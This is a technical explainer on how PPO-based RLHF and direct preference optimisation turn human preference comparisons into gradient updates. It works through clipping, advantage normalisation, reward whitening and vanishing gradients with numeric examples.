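# Reward signal and gradients in PPO-based RLHF and in direct preference optimisation

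## How the two methods turn preferences into updates

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its long first stage of training fits those probabilities to a large body of text. Developers usually add a shorter stage in which the model learns from comparisons, where a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The older way to use these comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a two-stage form of it. First a separate network learns to score responses, and then an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the language model to produce responses that score well. PPO also has uses outside language models, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues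 (2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) later showed that a developer can skip both the scoring network and the reinforcement learning. Its method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons with a loss about as simple as a classifier's.

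Both methods train a language model, called the policy, which defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Both also discourage the policy from drifting far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Both methods start from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. For example, the prompt might be a long forum post with a request for a one-sentence summary, where the labeller chooses a response that names the poster's actual problem over one that gets it wrong.

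### From a preference to a reward

Both methods start from the same assumption about where the labeller's choice came from. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that only the gap between two rewards determines the odds of a preference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

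When the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 between the rewards gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to both rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged. A probabilistic model is sensible because labellers often disagree. OpenAI's training labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

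PPO-based RLHF fits this hidden reward explicitly. The developer takes a copy of the language model, replaces the last layer (the one that produces token probabilities) with a layer that outputs a single number, and trains the result on preference pairs to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

This is ordinary maximum likelihood. If the reward model gives the preferred summary 1.5 and the other 0.5, the loss on the pair is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and a wider gap would lower it further. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it so that the labellers' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

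In PPO-based RLHF, training on the pair of forum-post summaries slightly adjusts the reward model, and the second stage does not use either summary again.

### The objective both methods share

The second stage needs a target, and "maximise the reward" is a bad one, because the reward model is only reliable on text that resembles what it saw in training. The usual target therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference model:

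$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the policy generates, of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also keeps responses varied and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found that they had to tune $\beta$ for PPO to perform well.

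### The PPO loop

Language generation involves discrete choices of tokens, so a developer cannot simply differentiate the expected reward through the generated text. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO instead use updates that multiply a scalar by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ of the sampled token. Lambert puts this general form at the centre of his treatment in *Reinforcement Learning*. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. The scalar's sign determines whether the update follows that direction or the opposite one, and its magnitude determines how strongly. Most of the machinery in PPO exists to compute this scalar, which is the learning signal.

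Each round begins with generation. The policy receives a batch of prompts and writes new responses, say a fresh forty-token summary of the forum post. The reward model then reads the finished summary and returns one score $R$. Next comes the KL penalty, which the usual implementation spreads over the tokens, so that the reward at token $t$ of a response of length $T$ is

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} R & \text{if } t=T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

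In a 40-token response, the first 39 tokens get only a penalty (or a small bonus, where the policy assigns the token a lower probability than the reference model does), and the last token also gets the score. The penalty at each step is non-negative on average, so longer responses tend to accumulate more of it. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) warns that this could stop a model from learning to write long chains of reasoning.

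A single score at the end gives little information about which of the forty tokens were responsible for it. PPO therefore trains another network, the value network, which reads the prompt and the tokens so far and predicts the total reward still to come. Its loss is the squared error between this prediction and the reward that followed. In the InstructGPT work, OpenAI initialised the value network from the reward model. The advantage is the reward that followed minus the value network's prediction. Subtracting this baseline reduces the gradient's noise, and leaves its expected value unchanged because the baseline depends only on the earlier text.

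There are several ways to take that difference. The one-step version, the temporal-difference residual, compares the prediction before a token with the prediction after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the text before token $t$ and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards (language-model training nearly always sets it to 1). Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed a weighted sum of these residuals, which has become the standard choice:

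$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

A three-token response shows the effect of $\lambda$. Suppose the final score is 1.2, the value network predicts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 before the three tokens, and there is no KL penalty. The residuals are then 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. With $\lambda=0$ these are the advantages, and the second token gets the most credit because the prediction rose most there. With $\lambda=1$ the advantages are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, which is the final score minus each prediction. Using $\lambda=0$ keeps variance low, but every error in the value network carries over into the advantages. Using $\lambda=1$ avoids that bias but adds noise, because each token's estimate depends on everything later in the response. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models, which is close to the noisy end.

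Finally, the policy takes its gradient steps, usually more than one on the same batch because generating responses is slow. Lambert puts common practice at one to four steps per batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer the model that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the probability ratio $\rho_t$, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The ratio is exactly 1 at the first step. Clipping removes a token's gradient once its ratio has moved far enough in the favoured direction, and advantage normalisation rescales the advantages across the batch. The loop then starts again with new responses from the updated policy.

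### The DPO loss in four steps

DPO trains directly on preference pairs, without PPO's reinforcement learning loop. Lambert gives the full algebra in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, but the argument has only four steps.

The first is to solve the shared objective exactly. For a fixed prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

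The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With this definition, the objective for the prompt rearranges to $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. With $\beta=0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

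Knowing the formula does not help directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. For forty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 that is about $10^{188}$ terms. The second move avoids computing it by turning the formula round and solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Third, substitute this expression for both rewards in the Bradley–Terry model. Fourth, notice that Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the rewards, and that $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses because it depends on the prompt alone. It cancels, and the intractable sum is gone:

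$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO then replaces $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and fits it by maximum likelihood, the same way PPO-based RLHF fits its reward model. The margin $m$ is the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses under the policy, minus the same difference under the reference model. With the scaled margin $z=\beta m$, the DPO loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(z)]$.

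This example uses the forum-post pair again, with invented but plausible numbers. The reference model gives the good summary a log-probability of −60 and the bad one −58, so the bad summary is more likely. Training starts from the reference model, where $m=0$ and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. Some steps later, the policy gives them −57 and −61. The good summary's log-probability minus the bad one's has risen from −2 to 4, so $m=6$. With $\beta=0.1$, $z=0.6$ and the loss is 0.44. If the true reward gap is 1, the optimum is at $m=10$.

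The substitution loses no expressive power. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every reward function consistent with Bradley–Terry is equivalent to one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, differing only by a shift that depends on the prompt. The derivation suggests that the responses come from the reference model, but responses in public datasets often come from another model. In such cases, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference.

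### Reward, learning signal and gradient norm

Discussions of which method has the "stronger signal" often slide between three quantities that can move independently.

| | PPO-based RLHF | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | The reward model's score, less the KL penalty | $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, implicit in the policy |
| Learning signal | The advantage times the probability ratio, or zero after clipping | The DPO weight $\beta\sigma(-z)$, positive for the chosen response and negative for the rejected one |
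| Gradient norm | Length of the vector that results from summing signal times $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the batch's tokens | Length of the corresponding vector over the batch's pairs |

In PPO, a high reward can come with almost no learning signal. If a summary scores 1.5 and the value network predicted 1.4, the advantage is only 0.1. A terrible summary that scores −2 when the network predicted −4 has an advantage of +2, so PPO raises its probability. In DPO, the weight on a pair shrinks as its implicit reward gap $z$ grows, which happens as training succeeds (in the example, the weight falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.035).

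The size of the gradient also depends on the policy, because the learning signal multiplies a vector whose length varies with the policy's token probabilities. Suppose the policy is choosing between two tokens. If it gives the sampled token a probability of 0.5, the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the model's final scores has length 0.71. At a probability of 0.99, the length is 0.014. The same advantage therefore produces a gradient about fifty times as large when the choice is uncertain as when it is nearly certain. In DPO, when the chosen and rejected responses begin with the same words, those words have no effect on the gradient because the contributions from the two responses cancel.

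Comparing raw numbers across methods is even more misleading. An advantage near 1 is twenty times a DPO weight of 0.05, but the update isn't necessarily twenty times as large, because the developer picks a separate learning rate for each method. Adam, the optimiser that Schulman and colleagues suggest for PPO, also divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so multiplying all the gradients by a constant has little effect on the step. The relative weights of examples still affect the step, as do changes too quick for the running estimate to follow.

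### What counts as a sample

Sample efficiency is performance gained per unit of data, so it depends heavily on the unit chosen. The original PPO paper counted timesteps in a simulated environment, which supplies rewards without human labels. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the generated response. A company paying for annotation cares more about the number of human labels, and the responses generated during PPO require no new ones because the reward model scores them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the InstructGPT datasets, which included about 33,000 prompts with human rankings for the reward model and another 31,000 without human labels for PPO.

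"One label" is ambiguous because OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data.

A comparison can use the same labels for both methods but train them on different amounts of text. Ivison and colleagues trained both on the same preference data, but PPO also learned from responses it generated during training. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiments, PPO also used unlabelled forum posts that DPO did not. Whether this extra text is an unfair advantage or the point of using PPO depends on which resource is scarce.

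PPO uses four models during training (policy, reference, reward and value) and spends much of its time generating text. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and a developer can run the reference model once over the dataset beforehand and store the log-probabilities. Compute efficiency is separate from label efficiency, so DPO could easily perform better than PPO for the same amount of compute but worse for the same number of human labels, or the reverse.

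### One optimum, two routes

PPO-based RLHF and DPO end at the same policy if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data are plentiful and varied enough, the policy can represent $\pi^*$, and training runs until it converges. Even then, they might learn at different speeds.

Real runs use finite labels and stop well short of that limit, so the result depends on which method is used. Rafailov and colleagues see an advantage for DPO in how it handles the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which acts as a baseline. Without a good substitute for this term, the policy gradient can be very noisy. PPO has to learn the substitute with a value network, which can be hard to train, whereas in DPO the term has already cancelled. Ivison and colleagues point to a disadvantage of DPO: it trains only on stored responses, which may limit exploration and hurt the quality of training. PPO recomputes its signal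 on responses from the current policy, good or bad, so the size of that signal depends on how the algorithm rescales and clips it in each round.

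## How clipping and normalisation shape PPO's signal

PPO changes a token's advantage in two ways before it becomes a learning signal. Normalisation rescales the advantages once per batch, soon after the policy has generated its responses. Clipping acts at every gradient step and depends on how far the policy has moved since generating the responses. Normalisation is mostly responsible for keeping PPO's updates at a steady size, although clipping is better known.

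### The clipped objective and its gradient

For each token, PPO maximises

$$L_t(\theta)=\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

The clip function leaves the probability ratio $\rho_t$ unchanged if it is between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer bound. Schulman and colleagues suggested $\varepsilon=0.2$. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of an early OpenAI project on summarising forum posts, uses the same value.

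When the advantage is positive, the minimum is $\rho_t\hat A_t$ until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$. Beyond that point it is the constant $(1+\varepsilon)\hat A_t$, which has no gradient. When the advantage is negative, the flat part lies below $1-\varepsilon$ instead. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, work through both cases. Since $\nabla\rho_t=\rho_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the result is

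$$\nabla_\theta L_t=\begin{cases}\rho_t\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) & \text{if } \hat A_t>0 \text{ and } \rho_t\le 1+\varepsilon,\\ & \text{or } \hat A_t<0 \text{ and } \rho_t\ge 1-\varepsilon,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a clip range of 0.2, the learning signal takes these values:

| Probability ratio | Signal when the advantage is +1 | Signal when the advantage is −1 |
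| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| 1.25 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −1.3 |

A token with an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 0.75 keeps its signal because it has become less likely even though it did better than expected. This can happen because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update aimed at one token also changes the probabilities of others. The signal of 0.75 pushes the token's probability back up.

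A token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 1.3 has also moved the wrong way, and its signal has no limit. At a ratio of 3, it would be −3. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) notes that PPO bounds the signal in the other three combinations of advantage sign and ratio direction. It mainly addresses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that has no value network. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a useful token in a bad response gets a negative advantage. This mistake is less common in PPO because it estimates advantages for each token.

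Clipping limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so the range is much tighter for rare tokens in absolute terms. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token that had a probability of 0.001 loses its upward gradient once it passes 0.0012. The limit has no effect on a token that started above about 0.83, because its probability would have to exceed 1 to reach that ratio. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert uses the term "token dropping" for the failure in which rare but important tokens, such as a key step in an argument, lose their gradient.

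Clipping doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays inside the interval. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further but puts no hard bound on the parameter update. One large step can move a token's ratio from 1.1 to 1.5, and updates from other tokens can keep moving it after the token's own gradient is zero.

### Clipping has no effect on the first update

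On the first gradient step after sampling, every ratio is still 1 and lies inside the clip interval, so the learning signal is the advantage itself. That makes it an ordinary policy-gradient step, with or without clipping. (In practice, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, so the measured ratios may differ a little from 1.)

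How much clipping can affect training depends on how often the developer reuses each batch. If the policy takes only one gradient step per batch, clipping never acts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* uses four steps on each batch of 512 responses, so clipping cannot act on the first step of each batch, or a quarter of all steps.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, reusing each batch many times. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with a clip range of 0.2. Without clipping or any other restraint, it averaged −0.39, though the average was negative only because of a very bad result on one task.

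Zhang and colleagues separately tested the ratio's two uses in language models, as the factor $\rho_t$ and in the clipping rule. They used GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With two updates per batch, replacing the factor $\rho_t$ by 1 reduced performance very little as long as they kept the clipping rule. Removing the clipping rule made training unstable. With one update per batch, where clipping is enabled but never takes effect, the model first improved and later collapsed.

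That collapse is a reason for caution about relying on clipping for stability, but it isn't strong evidence about PPO-based RLHF, because the models had at most 3 billion parameters, the rewards came from checkable answers, and most runs had no KL penalty, though GRPO also collapsed with a small one. A more relevant result is that a GRPO variant that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation stayed stable without clipping for the 300 steps of the test. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its smaller updates.

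### Normalisation holds the scale constant

Advantage normalisation replaces each advantage in the batch by

$$\tilde A_t=\frac{\hat A_t-\mathrm{mean}(\hat A)}{\mathrm{std}(\hat A)}.$$

Suppose a batch has four responses, with rewards of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1. For simplicity, each response is a single token, there is no KL penalty, and the value network makes the same prediction for all four. The rewards have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.071, so the normalised advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. If the rewards were a hundred times further apart, at −8, 2, 2 and 12, the standard deviation would also be a hundred times larger, at 7.1, and the normalised advantages would be the same.

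These figures come from dividing the sum of squares by the number of responses, as the code in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* does. The code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard deviation function's default setting, which in PyTorch divides by one less than that number and would give ±1.2. The difference is negligible for a real batch with thousands of tokens.

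Clipping has no effect in this example, because every ratio is 1. Without normalisation, the extreme signals would be ±0.1 in the narrow batch and ±10 in the wide one, and the first update would use them unchanged. On later updates, the clip interval would run from 0.8 to 1.2 in both batches. Clipping limits how far a token's probability can usefully move within one batch, while the size of the advantage affects how quickly it reaches that limit.

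PPO loses information about how large the difference in reward was. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a reward of 2.1 has a 55% chance of being preferred to one with a reward of 1.9, while a response with a reward of 12 is almost certain to be preferred to one with a reward of −8. The policy receives the same signal in both cases. If the rewards in a batch barely differ, normalisation enlarges the reward model's errors along with any real differences.

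Normalisation makes PPO's update steps independent of the reward's scale, which can vary a lot even between reward models trained on the same labels. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports mean scores of about 2.1, 0.9 and 4.8 for reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and standard deviations of 1.7, 1.4 and 1.9. The scale can also change during a run, as the policy's responses become better or more alike. Without normalisation, a learning rate that suits one reward model or stage of training could be too high or too low for another. According to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), the developers of TRL, an open-source training library, include normalisation in their PPO implementation and claim that it is important.

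Normalisation preserves the shape of the distribution. If 99 responses score 2.0 and one scores 3.0, the higher-scoring response gets a normalised advantage of about 9.9 and each of the others gets about −0.1. The average squared value is still 1, but one response accounts for 99% of the squared total.

Normalising advantages across the whole batch, as is usual in PPO, also preserves relative differences between prompts. Suppose the two responses to one prompt have advantages of ±0.1 and the two responses to another have ±1. Normalising all four together gives ±0.14 and ±1.41, so the second prompt keeps ten times the influence. GRPO normalises each prompt's responses separately, which would give ±1 for both. Lambert describes the resulting bias towards prompts on which the model's answers score almost the same.

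The formula breaks down when every advantage is identical, because the standard deviation is then zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that groups of equal scores provide no learning signal and that the code must avoid dividing by zero. Implementations do this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the constant is $10^{-8}$ and is added to the variance, so it only matters when the standard deviation is around 0.0001 or less. Advantages with a standard deviation well above that are still scaled to a standard deviation of about 1.

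### Why the loss curve is flat

The subtraction of the mean has an odd consequence for the PPO loss, which is the objective with its sign reversed. On the first step of each batch every ratio is 1, so

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}=-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\rho_t\tilde A_t=-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\tilde A_t=0.$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. If the code averages within each response first, the loss is only approximately zero, because tokens in short responses then count for more. Either way, the starting value does not depend on how good the policy is. A policy whose summaries score 0 on average and one whose summaries score 5 both start their next batch with a loss of about zero.

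The gradient isn't zero, because each advantage multiplies a different vector. If two tokens have advantages of +1 and −1, the loss is 0, but the update raises one token's probability and lowers the other's. As the ratios move apart, the loss becomes slightly negative. Clipping stops each token from improving the objective by more than $0.2\,|\tilde A_t|$, and the average of $|\tilde A_t|$ is at most 1, so the loss cannot go below −0.2. The policy then generates a new batch, and the loss returns to about zero.

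In supervised training such as DPO, a falling loss shows a better fit to a fixed dataset. OpenAI's *Part 3*, from an introductory course on reinforcement learning, warns against reading policy-gradient losses the same way, because there "the loss function means nothing." The gradient of a policy-gradient loss matches the negative gradient of performance only at the current parameters, with data from the current policy, so the connection ends after one step. Driving the loss down further on the same batch can make performance much worse.

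The curve labelled "loss" may be even less informative, because it often includes the value network's squared error. The code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds a tenth of that error to the policy loss. Since the policy loss stays near zero, most of the curve's movement could easily come from the value network.

The average reward on fresh responses and the KL divergence from the reference model are better guides. Many implementations also log a clip fraction, the share of tokens whose ratio is outside the interval. This can overstate how much signal is lost to clipping, because the usual calculation (including the one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*) ignores the sign of the advantage. A token with a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of −1 counts towards the clip fraction but still has a signal of −1.3.

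### The KL penalty makes the pull fall linearly

Normalisation hides a feature of the shared objective that is easy to derive. Treat a whole response as one action, and define its penalised reward as

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell(x,y),$$

where $\ell(x,y)$ is the response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, show how to write the policy gradient as an average over pairs of responses. For a single prompt, with both responses drawn from the current policy and with the penalised reward in place of the plain one, it is

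$$\nabla_\theta J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\tilde r(x,y_1)-\tilde r(x,y_2)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The factor in front of the gradient is the pull on the pair. Write $\Delta r$ for the difference between the two plain rewards. The KL terms combine into $\beta$ times the margin $m$, so the pull is

$$\tilde r(x,y_1)-\tilde r(x,y_2)=\Delta r-\beta m=\beta\,(m^*-m),\qquad m^*=\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

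The pull falls linearly as $m$ grows. For the pair of forum-post summaries, with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the pull is 1 at the start, 0.4 at a margin of 6, and 0 at the optimum of 10. If the policy overshoots to a margin of 12, the pull is −0.2, which moves the margin back towards 10. Without the KL penalty, the pull would stay at 1 at every margin.

The signal in raw PPO therefore fades as training succeeds. Normalisation undoes this fading when it is uniform across pairs. If the pull on every pair falls to 40% of its starting value, the standard deviation of the advantages also falls to 40%, and dividing by it restores the advantages to their old size. Only relative differences remain, so a pair close to its optimum gets less weight than a pair in the same batch that is still far away.

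When the policy has reached the optimum $\pi^*$, every response to a given prompt has the same penalised reward, $\beta\log Z(x)$, so with a perfect value network all advantages would be zero. A real value network makes small errors, and normalisation scales the resulting advantages up to a standard deviation of 1. PPO with normalised advantages therefore has no built-in tendency to settle, so the developer has to make it settle, usually by lowering the learning rate over the run.

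### Reward whitening is a different operation

"Whitening" usually means rescaling numbers to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so advantage normalisation and advantage whitening are the same thing. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier version of Lambert's textbook, uses "normalization" only for rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1.

Reward whitening rescales the per-token rewards before advantages are computed and normalised. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* it is optional, and it changes the spread of the rewards but keeps their mean. For example, the rewards 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 become 0.6, 2.0, 2.0 and 3.4. A set with the same mean and proportionally wider gaps gives the same result.

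Reward scaling is mostly redundant for the policy. Multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies the advantages by the same constant once the value network has adjusted, and advantage normalisation then divides it out. The more lasting benefit is a steadier scale for the value network's targets.

Whitening can still change what the policy learns. In the same reproduction, whitening the rewards led to shorter summaries, which a GPT judge preferred less often. At equal lengths, the summaries did about equally well with and without whitening. The summaries may have been shorter partly because whitening can mildly penalise length. For example, a 50-token response with a final score of 4.5 and, for simplicity, no KL penalty has rewards with a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.63. Whitening them while keeping the mean turns the final 4.5 into about 7.1 and each of the 49 zeros into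 about −0.05. If the rest of the batch looks similar, each extra token lowers the total reward by about 0.05.

Some implementations rescale only the reward model's score, before they add the KL penalty. This alters the objective because it changes the weight of the penalty relative to the score. Dividing the scores by 7 while leaving $\beta$ at 0.1 has the same optimum as keeping the original scores and raising $\beta$ to 0.7. Advantage normalisation avoids this problem in PPO because it comes after the penalty and scales the score and penalty together.

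### How the rest of PPO affects the constancy

#### The value network

Normalisation sets the size of the signal, whether the signal comes from differences between responses or from errors in the value network. Suppose a batch has two prompts with two responses each, and the true advantages are +0.1 and −0.1 for both prompts. An accurate value network would give normalised advantages of ±1, and the update would favour the better response to each prompt. If the network's prediction is instead too low by 1 for one prompt and too high by 1 for the other, the normalised advantages become 1.09 and 0.90 for the first prompt and −0.90 and −1.09 for the second. The root mean square is still 1, but the update raises the probability of both responses to the first prompt and lowers the probability of both responses to the second. The gap between the better and worse response to each prompt shrinks from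 2 to 0.2.

Such errors add noise rather than bias, but the noise increases the signal's variance, so normalisation scales down the useful part. In a related result, Wu and colleagues prove that adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards leaves all the preferences unchanged but alters PPO's updates, if the value network has the same initial weights. These constants don't affect DPO's updates.

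#### The token-level KL term

Each token's advantage combines the per-token KL penalties with the reward model's final score. The penalties tend to grow as the policy drifts from the reference model. Because normalisation fixes the overall scale of the advantages, more of the signal then goes into keeping the policy close to the reference model and less into raising the score. GRPO usually adds the penalty directly to the loss instead, so normalisation does not rescale it.

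#### Adam

Normalisation is useful even with Adam, because Adam's own rescaling lags behind sudden changes. If the reward spread doubles from one batch to the next, normalisation corrects for it at once, whereas Adam takes larger steps until its averages catch up.

Adam's correction also fails for very small gradients. Its denominator contains a constant that prevents division by zero, which *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* sets to $10^{-5}$. In a model with a billion parameters, a gradient of norm 1 spread evenly over all of them has entries of about $3\times10^{-5}$, only three times the constant. If the norm fell to 0.1, the typical step would shrink to about a third of its previous size. With a constant of $10^{-8}$, a common default, the step would hardly change. The effect of a drop in raw advantages can therefore depend heavily on which constant a codebase uses.

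Adam's step size also depends on how consistent the gradients are. When successive gradients point in different directions, their running mean is small compared with their typical size, so the step is small too. A PPO run can therefore take smaller and smaller steps as noise grows, even if the size of its learning signal stays constant.

### What "near-constant signal" means

Advantage normalisation makes the root mean square of the learning signal across a batch's tokens equal to 1 at the first gradient step, whatever the reward's scale, the value of $\beta$ or the stage of training. This requires the spread of the advantages to be well above the small constant that prevents division by zero.

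The average size of the signal moves away from 1 on later steps over the same batch. Clipping sets some tokens' signals to zero, which lowers the average, and the probability ratio multiplies the other tokens' signals. Those signals can be at most 1.2 times the normalised advantage, except where a token with a negative advantage has become much more likely. The average returns to 1 at the start of the next batch.

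The claim doesn't apply to the gradient norm, which also depends on how much probability the policy gives its tokens and how closely the tokens' contributions align in direction. With the same learning signals, the average of 10,000 contributions of equal length would be as long as any one of them if they all pointed the same way, but about a hundredth as long if they pointed in unrelated directions.

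## When the learned reward barely separates the model's own responses

If the reward model gives about the same score to every summary the policy writes for a prompt, PPO has little basis for favoring one over another, even if far better summaries exist. Tracking reward variance can reveal this problem. Reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses that the current policy generates for one prompt.

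### The policy gradient for two responses

Suppose the policy can write only two responses to a prompt, and let $p$ be the probability of the better one. Its log-odds are $\theta$, so $p=\sigma(\theta)$. If the rewards differ by $\Delta r$, the expected reward $J$ is the worse response's reward plus $p\,\Delta r$. Since $dp/d\theta=p(1-p)$, the expected policy gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=p(1-p)\,\Delta r.$$

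It is small when the rewards are close together, and also when the policy nearly always writes the same response:

| Probability of the better response | Reward gap | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 |

The small gradient is harmless when the policy already writes the better response with probability 0.99, because there is little left to learn. But it seriously slows learning at 0.01, because the policy writes the better response only once in a hundred samples and rarely gets a chance to reinforce it. With very small steps, a reward gap of 1, and time measured so that a gradient of 1 moves $\theta$ by 1 per unit, reaching even odds takes about 13 units from a starting probability of 0.1, 108 from 0.01 and 1,013 from 0.001.

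A KL penalty replaces $\Delta r$ with the linear pull $\Delta r-\beta m$ but leaves the factor $p(1-p)$ in place.

The reward variance in this example is $p(1-p)\,\Delta r^2$, so the gradient equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the standard deviation of the reward. The variance is lower when the reward gap $\Delta r$ is small or when the policy strongly favours one response.

### Vanishing gradients in language models

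Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a version of this for models that can write any number of responses. For rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient of the expected reward on a prompt $x$ satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(x)\|\;\le\;6\,L\,K\,s(x)^{2/3}.$$

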